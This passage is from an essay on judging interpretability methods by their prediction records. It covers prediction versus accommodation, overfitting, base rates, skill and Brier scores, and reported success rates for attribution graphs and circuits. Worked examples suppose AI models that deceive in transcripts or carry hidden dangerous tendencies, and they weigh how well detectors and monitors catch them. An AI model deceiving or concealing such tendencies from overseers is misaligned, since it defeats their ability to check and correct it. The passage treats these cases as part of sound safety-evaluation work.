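The test is harder to apply to explanations in words. Douglas and Magnus point out that Worrall's account needs a theory with a clear mathematical structure, so that people can agree on its free parameters. Suppose an analyst labels a feature "God", finds it active on a description of a mountain range, and changes the label to "awe-inspiring things". She has adjusted her explanation to fit the new example, but nobody can say how many free parameters an English phrase has.

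Worrall also thinks it strange to credit a person or a method when a theory is available. If a seismologist correctly predicts nine earthquakes in a row, we naturally conclude that her theory is good, and it would hardly matter if she had arrived at it by shaky reasoning. That seems right for earthquakes, because all nine predictions come from one theory. But an interpretability method produces a new explanation for each feature or prompt, and researchers test most of these explanations only a few times before moving on. No single explanation builds up much of a record, so to learn from past successes, we have to credit them to the method.

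### Overfitting and the Akaike score

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that the problem with accommodation is the risk of overfitting, which a theorist can avoid. Measurements contain errors, so even a true theory should miss most data points by a little. A theory that passes through nearly every point has probably fit the errors along with the pattern, and it will do badly on new data. In their example, Penny and Annie end up with the same data. Penny builds her theory on the first part and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers after seeing all of it. Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, but we can't tell whether Annie did.

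Sometimes we can tell by other means. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed in 1973 how to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from the old data alone:

score = log *P*(data | *L*(*M*)) − *k*

Here *M* is a model with *k* adjustable numbers, and *L*(*M*) is the version of it that fits the data best. The first term is higher when the fit is better, and the second subtracts one point for each adjustable number.

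Because it has 4,000 weights and only 500 training examples, a linear probe can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if a coin toss decided the labels. A perfect fit makes the first term about 0, so the probe scores about −4,000. Pure guessing has no adjustable numbers and gives each label a probability of one half, so it scores 500 × log(1/2), or about −347. Guessing therefore scores much higher, and this comparison doesn't require testing the probe on new examples.

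Hitchcock and Sober argue that who predicted what makes no further difference if evaluators can compute and compare such scores, or if Penny and Annie propose the same theory. They even prefer a model that uses all the data, with the score as a guard against overfitting, to one that keeps some data back for a prediction. They think a record of predictions helps when an evaluator can't score the models and either suspects overfitting or doesn't know whether anyone took precautions against it. They don't say how common that is.

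Douglas and Magnus reply that the score can't make prediction redundant, because it depends on assumptions that it can't be used to check. The probe example breaks one of them, since the formula is an approximation for cases with plenty of data per adjustable number. A modeller can also keep *k* artificially low by setting all but one of a curve's coefficients by hand and presenting the result as a one-parameter model. For theories, there are often no parameters to count. Newtonian mechanics in general has no definite number of them, although a Newtonian description of a particular system does. For a probe, the obvious remedy is to test it on examples that nobody used in training, which means making predictions.

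### One risky prediction against many easy ones

Deborah Mayo thinks evidence should be judged by how severely it tests a hypothesis. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would probably have failed it. Predictions often provide severe tests, but so can evidence that was used to build the hypothesis. If a teacher averages her students' exam scores and gets 540, her claim about the average comes entirely from the data, but it would be almost impossible for the claim to fit those data if it were false.

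Severity also explains why some accommodation is worthless. One study that Mayo discusses compared many childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting, and found several high correlations. With so many comparisons, some high correlations were likely to appear by chance. If researchers make 200 comparisons and accept any result that chance would produce one time in 20, they should expect to accept about ten results even if none of the experiences and traits are related.

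On this view, the length of a record can be misleading. If the probability that a method is reliable starts at 5%, as before, 20 correct predictions that each had a 90% chance of being right by luck raise it to about 30%. A single correct prediction that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right by luck raises it to about 98%. One success that was unlikely to come from luck can therefore outweigh many that were likely to, and a hit rate discards most of the evidence because it counts them all equally.

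The 98%, however, depends on Maher's all-or-nothing assumption about reliability. Suppose instead that a method produces a true explanation 30% of the time, and that one of the true ones passes a very severe test. The result is excellent evidence for that explanation and shows that the method can succeed, but it doesn't reveal the 70% failure rate, which anyone who wants to use the method on a new model needs to know.

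Mayo's account also helps decide when researchers may leave a failure out of the record. During the solar eclipse of 1919, astronomers tested Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity bends starlight. Two sets of results agreed with him, and a third, from Sobral in Brazil, did not. The astronomers discarded the third set because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo defends this by saying that the claim about the mirror had passed a severe test of its own, but the philosopher Robert Hudson argues that there was legitimate reason to doubt that claim. By Mayo's standard, a researcher who blames a failed prediction on a software bug should be able to demonstrate the bug.

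### How many methods are reliable to begin with

A method can pass a fairly demanding test and still probably be unreliable. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, explain why with an imaginary disease that affects one person in 1,000. A test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test will flag about 50 healthy ones along with the one who has the disease, so someone who tests positive has about a 1 in 51 chance of being ill, or 2%, rather than the 95% that the false positive rate might suggest.

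They object to the "no-miracles" argument, which holds that our best scientific theories must be at least roughly true because their success would otherwise be miraculous. They say nobody can draw this conclusion without knowing how common true theories were among the candidates.

The same calculation applies to interpretability methods. Suppose 5 of 100 candidate methods are reliable, and a test is one that reliable methods always pass and unreliable ones pass one time in ten. All 5 reliable methods pass, along with 9 or 10 of the other 95, so only about a third of the methods that pass are reliable. If unreliable methods' chances of passing are independent from test to test, 84% of the methods that pass two such tests are reliable, as are 98% of those that pass three. If only one candidate in 1,000 is reliable, about 50% of the methods that pass all three tests are reliable.

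Defenders of the no-miracles argument have questioned whether the comparison with the disease is fair. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, replies that the objection assumes someone has drawn theories at random from a population, as a doctor might screen people at random, and that the argument does not work this way. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) replies that the argument concerns only well-established theories, not current theories in general.

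Restricting the group creates a problem that Magnus and Callender anticipated. Scientists keep theories largely because they succeed, so nearly every theory that survives will be successful, whether or not it is true. The same problem arises in interpretability when researchers use a benchmark to decide which methods get published. Every published method will have done well on that benchmark, so they need a fresh test to separate reliable methods from lucky ones.

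The objection is weaker against interpretability than against the no-miracles argument, because base rates are easier to find in narrower disputes. Nobody can independently count the true theories in science, but researchers can train a known behaviour into a model and count how many methods find it. Even when the base rate is unknown, an easy test is useful for deciding what to examine more thoroughly. In the disease example, the test cuts the number of people who need further examination from 1,000 to 51.

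### Findings that convince by themselves

Some interpretability researchers also defend judging findings directly. Olah and Jermyn, in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), argue that a young field should rely heavily on qualitative observation because it doesn't yet know which quantities are worth measuring. Robert Hooke, for example, needed no error bars when he discovered cells under the microscope. His drawings show too much detail to be noise, and the wrong kind of detail to come from a flaw in the lens. They would be just as convincing if he had first looked at hundreds of uninteresting specimens and never mentioned them.

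Olah and Jermyn use "the signal of structure" to mean a pattern that must come from the object under study, even if nobody understands it yet. One of their examples comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, where the weights connecting a set of curve-detecting units form a pattern too intricate to be chance.

They are therefore suspicious of numbers, because a researcher can measure something precisely without knowing whether it tracks the property of interest. This happened to their own team while working on a new way of training sparse dictionaries. The summary statistics looked promising, and the team learned that they were misleading only when it later inspected the features. A hit rate is also a summary statistic, and a method could achieve a high one by predicting only what everybody already expects.

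Lange's alternating coin supports part of this defence. Anyone who sees half of the curve-detector pattern will expect the other half, just as anyone who sees the tosses alternate will expect the next toss to continue the pattern. A record of past predictions would add very little support to either expectation. The argument that a collection of successes leaves the failure rate unknown doesn't count against Hooke's discovery, because he was trying to show that cells exist, not how often microscopes find them.

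But the network pattern leaves much more undetermined than the coin pattern, which determines the next toss. Olah and Jermyn acknowledge that people could argue over what the curve-detector weights mean. Visible structure is good evidence that something is there, but much weaker evidence for any particular account of what it does or how the model will behave on a new input.

The structure also has to come from the network, rather than from the input or the way researchers process the results. Olah and Jermyn warn that some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a network's decision, look strikingly orderly mostly because the original picture was. Attribution graphs call for similar caution because some of their neatness comes from pruning and hand-sorting. Olah and Jermyn concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research.

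### When a record adds information

A method's record adds little when the explanation is simple and the evidence is plentiful. If a feature is active on all of 10,000 randomly chosen French passages and on none of 10,000 in other languages, the label "French" is well supported, even if somebody thought of it after seeing the data and the method got other explanations wrong.

A record of predictions becomes informative when an explanation is hard to inspect. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that theorists trying to accommodate data may "fudge", making unnatural adjustments without noticing. He added that other scientists can't always detect this because the support for a theory is "translucent, not transparent". Syrjänen objects that Lipton never showed that fudging deceives scientists in practice. In interpretability, the cat-and-car neuron is at least some reason to worry about this.

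A record also helps when an explanation has many adjustable parts that nobody can count. The person who makes an attribution graph chooses how much to prune, which nodes to group together and what to call each group. These choices aren't included in *k*, the number of parameters in Akaike's formula, so the formula can't be used to check whether the graph is overfitted. Correct predictions about new prompts can provide some evidence that it isn't.

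The remaining condition is a hidden search. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, fits her theory to it, and then publicly "predicts" what she already knows. Her theory and evidence might be the same as an honest colleague's, but most people would feel she had lied about something important.

Trying many explanations and reporting only the best can mislead readers even when everyone is honest. If 1,024 people each guess ten coin tosses, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will get all ten right, and anyone who hears only about that person will be impressed. Similarly, a feature's label can look impressive because an analyst tried 40 labels and reported the best one. Readers can't tell from the label that there were 39 others, but they can allow for them if the record includes every attempt.

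Dellsén argues, however, that data are more likely to be manipulated or fabricated when a theorist predicted them than when she fitted her theory to them afterwards. A researcher who has committed herself to a result has a motive to make the data agree, while one who hasn't can change the theory. A record is therefore more trustworthy if someone other than the method's inventors collects the results.

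## How to score a method on its predictions

Biologists have kept an independent record of this kind for protein structures since 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Every two years the organisers of CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) collect chains whose shapes laboratories have just worked out or soon will, but haven't published. Research groups submit predicted shapes by a deadline, and independent assessors compare them with the measured ones. Because the groups don't have the measured shapes when they submit, they can't fit their predictions to them. The organisers also publish the results for every target, so groups can't leave out their failures.

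In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92 out of 100 at CASP, far ahead of every other entry. Many biologists accepted the method because of its record of predictions, months before DeepMind published a full account of how it worked.

Interpretability has only small contests so far. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which four teams located the parts of a model behind a behaviour, and the organisers scored them on private test data. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, propose a contest closer to CASP. Contestants get an olympiad mathematics problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model will still solve it after specified changes to the problem. The test problems are unpublished, and the organisers run each entry offline on their own servers.

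Most interpretability studies are not part of any contest, so their authors have to supply the same safeguards themselves.

### Writing the claim down first

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, a May 2026 position paper by Isabelle Lee, Emmy Liu and colleagues, argues that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some test result could show it to be wrong. It is reproducible if it holds up when researchers repeat the analysis, including on inputs unlike the original ones, and predictive if it states in advance what should happen under specified conditions. The authors rate four families of methods by judgement rather than by counting successes and failures, and none meets all three standards. Probes pass on reproducibility and sparse autoencoders get a "no", while both get a "maybe" on the other two standards.

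Their main example, a hypothetical translation model, shows why researchers need to state what would disprove a claim. In the model's training data, every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. One neuron makes the model choose the masculine Spanish article "el". The neuron could stand for "doctor", in which case the model infers gender from profession, or it could stand for "male". Every sentence in the training data fits both readings, so telling them apart requires a different kind of sentence, such as one about a female doctor, for which only the first reading implies that the neuron will be active.

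A usable claim might be that a neuron will be active on at least 80% of sentences about female doctors, and that the "doctor" reading has failed if it is active on fewer. By contrast, hardly any result could refute the claim that a feature is "related to deception".

The next step is to fix the list of cases, preferably by drawing them at random from a population that the researchers have described. If they need data to form the claim, they can split the data. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) used one part of the data to pick five of a model's 144 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) and another part to measure the effect of disabling them. The average effect on a copying task was 0.412 nats (a logarithmic unit of probability), compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads, and none of 1,000 random draws matched it. The prediction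 that these heads matter therefore succeeded. The paper calls the evidence that they matter specifically for copying only suggestive, since disabling them may also disrupt the model more generally.

Researchers also need a rule for deciding when a test is invalid. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports a screen of 50 features for abrupt changes in a model's behaviour as someone turns a feature up. The researchers preregistered the screen, recording their plan before collecting the data, and found no such changes. But turning features up had damaged the model's writing, in some cases cutting the variety of its vocabulary to a third of normal, and the standard checks had missed this. The damage caused the null result, so the result isn't evidence that abrupt changes are rare. Researchers should still write the rule in advance, because otherwise they could explain away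 any failed prediction by calling the test invalid.

Preregistration became common in psychology after many published findings failed to replicate, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that history as an example for interpretability to follow. A few studies of model internals have preregistered their predictions. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, studied what goes wrong inside a model when someone merges two specialised versions of it, and froze 81 predictions before seeing the relevant data. Of the original 14, seven held, four failed and three were "split", meaning that the general claim was right but the number fell outside the predicted range. The hit rate is 50% if splits count as misses and 71% if they count as hits, so researchers should also decide how to count splits before the test.

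Preregistration alone can't stop the kind of secret search that Douglas and Magnus imagine. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes that researchers also disclose their pilot runs, including how many prompts and models they tried. This still relies on honesty, but researchers who wanted to hide a search would have to lie about it rather than just leave it out. Fixing thresholds is also useful because it makes failures definite, and *Polymorphism Is Rotation* credits three of its most useful results to thresholds that did this.

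### One success, named before or after

Suppose a weak method gives a correct explanation on 10% of prompts and a strong one on 50%, and you don't know which a team is using. The team names a prompt in advance, runs the method and succeeds. The strong method had a 50% chance of this and the weak one 10%, so the success favours the strong method by 5 to 1.

Now suppose the team runs the method on 20 prompts and shows you one success. You learn only that the method succeeded at least once. The strong method is almost certain to do so. The weak one fails on all 20 prompts with probability 0.9^20, or about 0.12, so it succeeds at least once about 88% of the time. The evidence favours the strong method by 1/0.88, or about 1.14 to 1.

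The remedy is to report all 20 results.

| What the team reports | Odds, strong method to weak |
|---|---|
| A success on one prompt named in advance | 5 to 1 |
| One success chosen from 20 tries | 1.14 to 1 |
| Exactly 10 successes in 20 tries | about 27,000 to 1 |
| Exactly 5 successes in 20 tries | 1 to 2.2 |
| Exactly 2 successes in 20 tries | about 1 to 1,600 |

A team with five good explanations could publish an impressive gallery, yet five successes in 20 slightly favour the weak method.

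### Hit rate, skill and abstentions

The hit rate needs a baseline beside it, and the usual way of combining them is a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

Skill is the share of the baseline's errors that the method removes, net of any new ones it introduces. A skill of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no improvement, and a negative score means the method made predictions worse. In the earlier example, a team got 42 of 60 predictions right. If a colleague without the method got 39, the method's skill is 0.05/0.35, or 0.14. If the colleague got 20, it is 0.55.

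Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use the same formula under the name Normalized Simulatability Gain. They tested the explanations that 18 language models write for their own answers. These explanations are a different source of evidence from activations, but they can be scored the same way. A second model guessed how the first would answer a similar question, once with the explanation and once without. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations raised the accuracy of its guesses by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, and the skill scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37.

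Skill becomes unstable when the baseline is nearly perfect. If the baseline gets 98 of 100 cases right, one more correct answer raises the skill from 0 to 0.5. Mayne and colleagues warn about this. The simplest protection is to publish the two accuracies with the score.

Abstentions can inflate a hit rate without anyone intending it. Suppose a method produces a readable explanation for 40 of 100 prompts, and 36 of the resulting predictions are correct. "90% accuracy" is true of those 40, but they may have been the easy ones. If the baseline gets 34 of the 40 right and 36 of the other 60, it scores 70 overall. Someone who uses the method when it answers and the baseline when it doesn't will score 72. The skill over all 100 prompts is 0.07, compared with 0.33 on the 40 that the method answered. A fair report gives the number of abstentions and the score over all the prompts.

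The baseline has to have the same data and effort. An analyst who spends a week with attribution graphs also spends a week reading the model's answers, and may learn more from the answers. The comparison should be with a similar analyst who gets the same week and the same number of queries to the model but no graphs. (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, control for this by giving every predictor the same ten queries.)

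The choice of baseline also matters. For the olympiad task, Štefánik and colleagues built a probe that was right 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier that uses only signs of the model's confidence during reasoning scored 69%. Both figures varied a good deal between repetitions, so it isn't certain which is more accurate, but anyone who reports 65% for a method and mentions only the 50% baseline would mislead readers.

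### Probabilities and rare behaviours

Many predictions come with a degree of confidence, which the Brier score and the log score take into account. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. The log score is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Saying 50% every time gives a log score of 0.693.

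Under both scores, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a Brier penalty of 0.21, while one who says 100% can expect 0.30. The scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. Being wrong at 99% instead of 90% raises the Brier penalty only from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the log penalty, from 2.3 to 4.6, and being wrong at 100% makes the log penalty infinite. The log score therefore suits safety monitoring better, because confidently calling something harmless when it isn't can be the most damaging error there.

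Zhu's study provides a rare worked example because it lists a prior confidence for each prediction. Nine of the 14 predictions have a numerical confidence and a clear outcome. Their Brier score is 0.242 and their log score is 0.678, barely better than assigning 50% to every prediction. The confidences averaged 59%, and 56% of the predictions held, so Zhu was not overconfident, but the confidences did little to distinguish the predictions that held from those that failed. Nine predictions are too few to judge a forecaster. Readers can calculate these scores only because Zhu also reported the predictions that failed.

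Accuracy is a poor measure of a method that looks for rare behaviour. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transcripts contain deception, and a detector flags 28 transcripts, 8 of which are deceptive. Its recall, the share of deceptive transcripts that it catches, is 8/10, or 80%. Its precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are deceptive, is 8/28, or about 29%. It makes 22 errors (20 false alarms and 2 misses), so its accuracy is 97.8%. A detector that never flags anything catches no deception but is 99% accurate. With that detector as the baseline, the first detector's skill score for accuracy is −1.2.

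Precision also depends on how common the behaviour is, as in the earlier disease example. If 100 of the 1,000 transcripts were deceptive, and the detector still caught the same share of deceptive transcripts and falsely flagged the same share of honest ones, its precision would rise to about 81%. Researchers who test on a set that is half deceptive and half honest will see even higher precision, but it will not carry over to ordinary use.

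### How many predictions it takes

Maher's formula in its simple form allows only perfect and random methods. A more realistic calculation treats the method's long-run hit rate as an unknown number between 0 and 1. If every value is equally plausible at the start, then after *h* hits in *n* tries the expected hit rate is

(*h* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Five hits in 20 tries give an estimate of 6/22, or about 27%, slightly above the raw 25% because the starting assumption pulls it towards one half. The uncertainty is more important than the average. There is a 95% probability that the true rate lies between about 11% and 47%. With 25 hits in 100, the range narrows to roughly 18% to 34%.

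This is called beta-binomial updating, and it uses a beta distribution to describe the uncertainty about the rate. It can also include earlier experience. If similar methods have tended to succeed about 80% of the time, an evaluator might count that as 8 hits in 10 tries. Adding the new results, 5 hits in 20 tries, gives (8 + 5)/(10 + 20), or 43%. People will disagree about the 8 in 10, but the disagreement matters less as results accumulate.

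Comparing two methods takes far more data than most people expect. Suppose one is right 80% of the time and the other 75%, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference while accepting a 5% risk of finding one that isn't there. The standard formula for the number of predictions per method is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.05)²

which comes to roughly 1,090. The gap enters as a square, so larger differences are much cheaper to find, and about 250 predictions each are enough to separate 85% from 75%.

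Researchers can also save effort by testing both methods on the same cases. Then only the cases where one method is right and the other is wrong affect the comparison. If an interpretability tool corrects 10% of an analyst's predictions and makes another 5% wrong, about 470 cases are enough to detect the improvement.

All these figures assume independent predictions, which are rare. The olympiad contest plans 240 test items, made by pairing 30 problems with 8 models. Štefánik and colleagues treat the pairing as a source of extra data. It does add some, but a problem that is easy to disguise will probably mislead several models at once. If a contestant's results on the same problem have a correlation of 0.3 across models, the usual correction divides 240 by 1 + 7 × 0.3, leaving the equivalent of about 77 independent items, or 30 if the correlation were perfect.

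### Who earns the score

A score belongs primarily to whatever produced the predictions, usually a tool together with a person or a language model that reads its output. Huegerich (2025), in *A pragmatic justification for predictive methods*, defines a predictive method as the whole procedure from input to prediction, including any tacit knowledge the user needs. Huegerich adds that a step deserves no credit if it never changed a prediction. An analyst can easily apply this rule by writing down each prediction before opening the attribution graph and again afterwards. If the two lists are the same, only the analyst deserves credit for the predictions.

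A report has to specify who was using a method's output, because the same output can help some users and harm others, and no single skill score describes both effects. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five other models, which had to predict what the trained models would do on altered inputs. The explanations helped the weaker predictors and made the stronger ones worse. They were specific and confident but often wrong, and the stronger predictors did better by relying on the transcript.

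CASP handles part of this problem by separating automatic servers, which have about three days to return a structure, from human experts, who have about three weeks. Interpretability studies could likewise keep separate records for automatic procedures and for experts who sort graphs by hand.

A high score can also come from the design of the test rather than from the tool or the analyst. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a common test of feature labels, in which a language model reads a label and a passage with certain tokens marked, then decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. For 500 random features of GPT-2 small, these scorers averaged 0.838 on a scale where guessing earns 0.5. Answering yes whenever the middle token was marked, without using the label, scored 0.979.

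The shortcut works because Neuronpedia, the website that stores the tests, usually crops each positive example so that the feature's strongest activity falls in the middle. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, and under a different assumption about the negative examples, the shortcut scores 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models. In the few cases where the shortcut and the right answer disagree, the language models rarely followed the shortcut. This suggests that they probably do read the labels, but a high score on this test can't establish that.

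Chen proposes publishing each score alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation, and repeating the test with explanations shuffled between features. On passages cut at random places, one scorer's guesses about where features are active correlated with the truth at 0.331 when it had the right explanations and 0.013 when it had shuffled ones. The drop is good evidence that the explanations were responsible for the score.

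### Which cases belong in the record

A hit rate describes a reference class, the past cases that someone considers relevantly similar to the new one. A method that succeeds on 70% of short English prompts to a small model might do much better or worse on long conversations with a large one. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from related research on when separately trained networks come to represent things alike. Its main preregistered predictions held in two simplified theoretical models, but several failed on trained networks that don't meet the theory's assumptions. A hit rate pooled across both settings would misstate how well the predictions did in each.

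Huegerich suggests that people who disagree about the class should widen it, eventually to everything they might want to predict, and weight the cases by importance. That settles the dispute in principle, but moves the disagreement to the weights. Narrow classes leave too few predictions in each class for a precise score. If 200 predictions are divided evenly among ten kinds of prompt, each kind has 20, the sample size that left a range of 11% to 47% above. The practical compromise is to name a few classes before the test and report each one separately, as CASP does with easier and harder proteins. Sharkey and colleagues say that scoring methods on their average and worst cases, as well as their best, is one of the field's open problems.

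The test inputs also should be neither too similar to the original nor too different from it. If a new input is almost identical to the one an explanation covers, predicting the same answer will usually work. If it is too different, the test measures something other than the explanation. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example in which a model says a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains this by comparing their weights. The model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill depends mostly on the model's information about dollar bills, so a wrong prediction of that answer doesn't count against the explanation.

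Excluding unclear cases also narrows the class. The olympiad contest will drop problems that a model doesn't consistently pass or fail. This makes predictions easier to mark, but someone choosing a model for real use will meet the unclear cases as well.

Finally, even a well-chosen set of cases becomes less reliable as people tune their methods to it. If 50 worthless methods guess on a test of 100 yes-or-no questions, the best will typically score about 61%. One team that tries 50 versions of its method gets the same boost. Hiding the answers doesn't prevent this if the team sees its score after every attempt, so Štefánik and colleagues also limit the number of submissions.

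CASP avoids the problem by using new proteins in every round. Interpretability researchers could use new language models in the same way. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers who use language models in experiments register their analysis before the model they will run it on is released. Prompts tuned to get a desired result from one model often fail to get it from another. The registration has to define which future models qualify, precisely enough for an outsider to decide, which is hard because companies keep adding and withdrawing models. Feature labels and graphs from the old model won't apply to the new one, so interpretability researchers would have to run the whole procedure again. The result would test the method, not any explanation it had already produced.

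## Success rates that researchers report, and attempts to repeat them

Few interpretability researchers have scored their methods this strictly. Some have estimated how often their own method works, and others have run a method twice to see whether it gives the same answer. The estimates depend on the judgement of researchers who would like their method to succeed. Repeating a method is a more neutral test, but a limited one, because a method can give the same wrong answer every time.

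### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they add that this share is hard to measure precisely.

The researchers who built the method also judged the results, and they set no threshold for "satisfying". They come closest to defining it when they describe the failures as cases where they couldn't reach a satisfactory account of the mechanism behind a behaviour. They estimate that even their best case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

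They trace the failures to several weaknesses. The stand-in for the model's MLPs is inexact, and whatever it misses goes into "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. The stand-in may also split one concept among several features, which makes a single mechanism look like two. Some chains of influence in a graph may not exist in the original model, and the graphs don't explain attention.

Their work on poetry shows how hard it can be to classify a failure. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. This is good evidence of planning, but they found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the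 model didn't plan or the dictionary lacked the right features.

The quarter is therefore the share of prompts on which the method gave an answer the researchers found satisfying, and the share of correct predictions could be higher or lower. The researchers did make predictions, because they labelled and grouped features before measuring the effects of interventions, and the results could have contradicted the graphs. In one test, the model had completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers replaced its Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento".

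But they ran these tests on prompts they had chosen as interesting, without preregistering hypotheses or making a blinded comparison. Their technique also guaranteed some of the agreement, because it fixes the activity of features in the layers before a chosen point, so they give most weight to changes in the model's answer. They didn't draw the prompts from a defined population, so the figure of a quarter can't be assumed to hold for other prompts.

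The figure still gives a reason to be cautious about negative results. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden dangerous tendency, and that a graph would reveal it a quarter of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the graph shows nothing, the probability that the model has the tendency falls only from 10% to 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise write that a failure to find problems would justify only "a very modest update".

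### Why the model looked where it did

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) returned to the missing account of attention in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They state that this gap made attribution graphs useless for many prompts. One prompt mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The original graph had a strong arrow from the first "Sally" to the answer. The arrow is correct but unhelpful, because it doesn't show why the model attended to that word instead of another.

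An attention head determines how much one token attends to another by computing a score for each pair of tokens. The score is *x*ᵀ*Wy*, where *x* is the list of activations at the attending token, *y* is the list at the other token, and *W* is a grid of numbers belonging to the head. The original graphs treated the resulting attention patterns as given. Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to write *x* and *y* as sums of features, plus a remainder. Multiplying out the sums splits the score into contributions from each pair of features, plus terms for the remainder. They also record how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph.

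In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers stopped those heads from detecting the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunts' names instead.

Two other cases are closer to real predictions, because the team had published the hypotheses before it could test them. It had suggested that "opposite heads" turn "small" into "large" when the model completes a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit". With the new method, it found heads that respond to features for the idea of an opposite. Suppressing those features made the model offer synonyms of "petit", such as "faible". The team had also suggested that the model answers multiple-choice questions by attending to a "correct answer" feature. The results of moving that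 feature from the right option to a wrong one supported this hypothesis.

The new method explains a head's score for one token but not the competition between tokens, so researchers still have to search by hand for whatever kept attention away from the alternatives. The arrows that pass through MLPs are also no longer simple sums, and may hold only for the prompt under study. Kamath and colleagues call the change "a significant qualitative improvement". Their examples make this plausible, but can't be used to update the reported success rate of a quarter.

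### One task and several circuits

A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out a task. In one of the most famous circuit studies, from 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, Mary. The researchers attributed the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from John, and a final group copies the remaining name. Researchers have since used the task as a standard test for new methods.

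Wang's team, like most that followed, averaged over many prompts. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every prompt that a model answered correctly. They wrote 15 sentence templates, each in two versions, one naming Mary first and the other naming John first. With 100 examples of each version, they had 3,000 prompts. They measured the distance between two circuits as the share of their distinct parts that appeared in only one of them. Two circuits of ten parts each, with five in common, would have a distance of 10/15, or 0.67.

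None of the three models tested had a single circuit for the task. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two families, depending on which name came first. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they grouped by the wording of the sentence, and the order of the names hardly mattered. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits did not group cleanly by name order or by wording. Circuits for prompts from the same template differed nearly as much as circuits from the whole set.

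This doesn't refute the 2022 explanation. The families were clearest when the comparison included which signals passed between components, and less clear when it covered only the components and their connections. Some routes recurred across families, and in other cases different heads did similar jobs. But an average can be wrong about every prompt. If disabling a head lowers the model's accuracy by ten points when Mary comes first and has no effect when John does, a balanced set of prompts will show an average loss of five points.

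Franco and colleagues think such differences may partly explain why Méloux and colleagues found in 2025 that circuits can change substantially with the sample of prompts and the settings of the discovery method. This is plausible, because a sample with more sentences of one type would produce a different average circuit even if the circuit for each sentence stayed the same. Someone testing a circuit could check this by scoring its predictions separately for each sentence type.

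### Another team tries circuit tracing

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes an attempt to apply attribution graphs to a task that other researchers had already explained. In this task, GPT-2 small should continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien found neurons that work together to suppress earlier years and promote later ones.

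Goodfire's team trained its own stand-in for the model, with 589,824 features, and drew the graph for the 1711 prompt. For each of the ten most likely answers, the team selected the 16 most influential features. It then measured how those features affected the answer for about 100 different starting years, so the test included prompts that the graph didn't cover.

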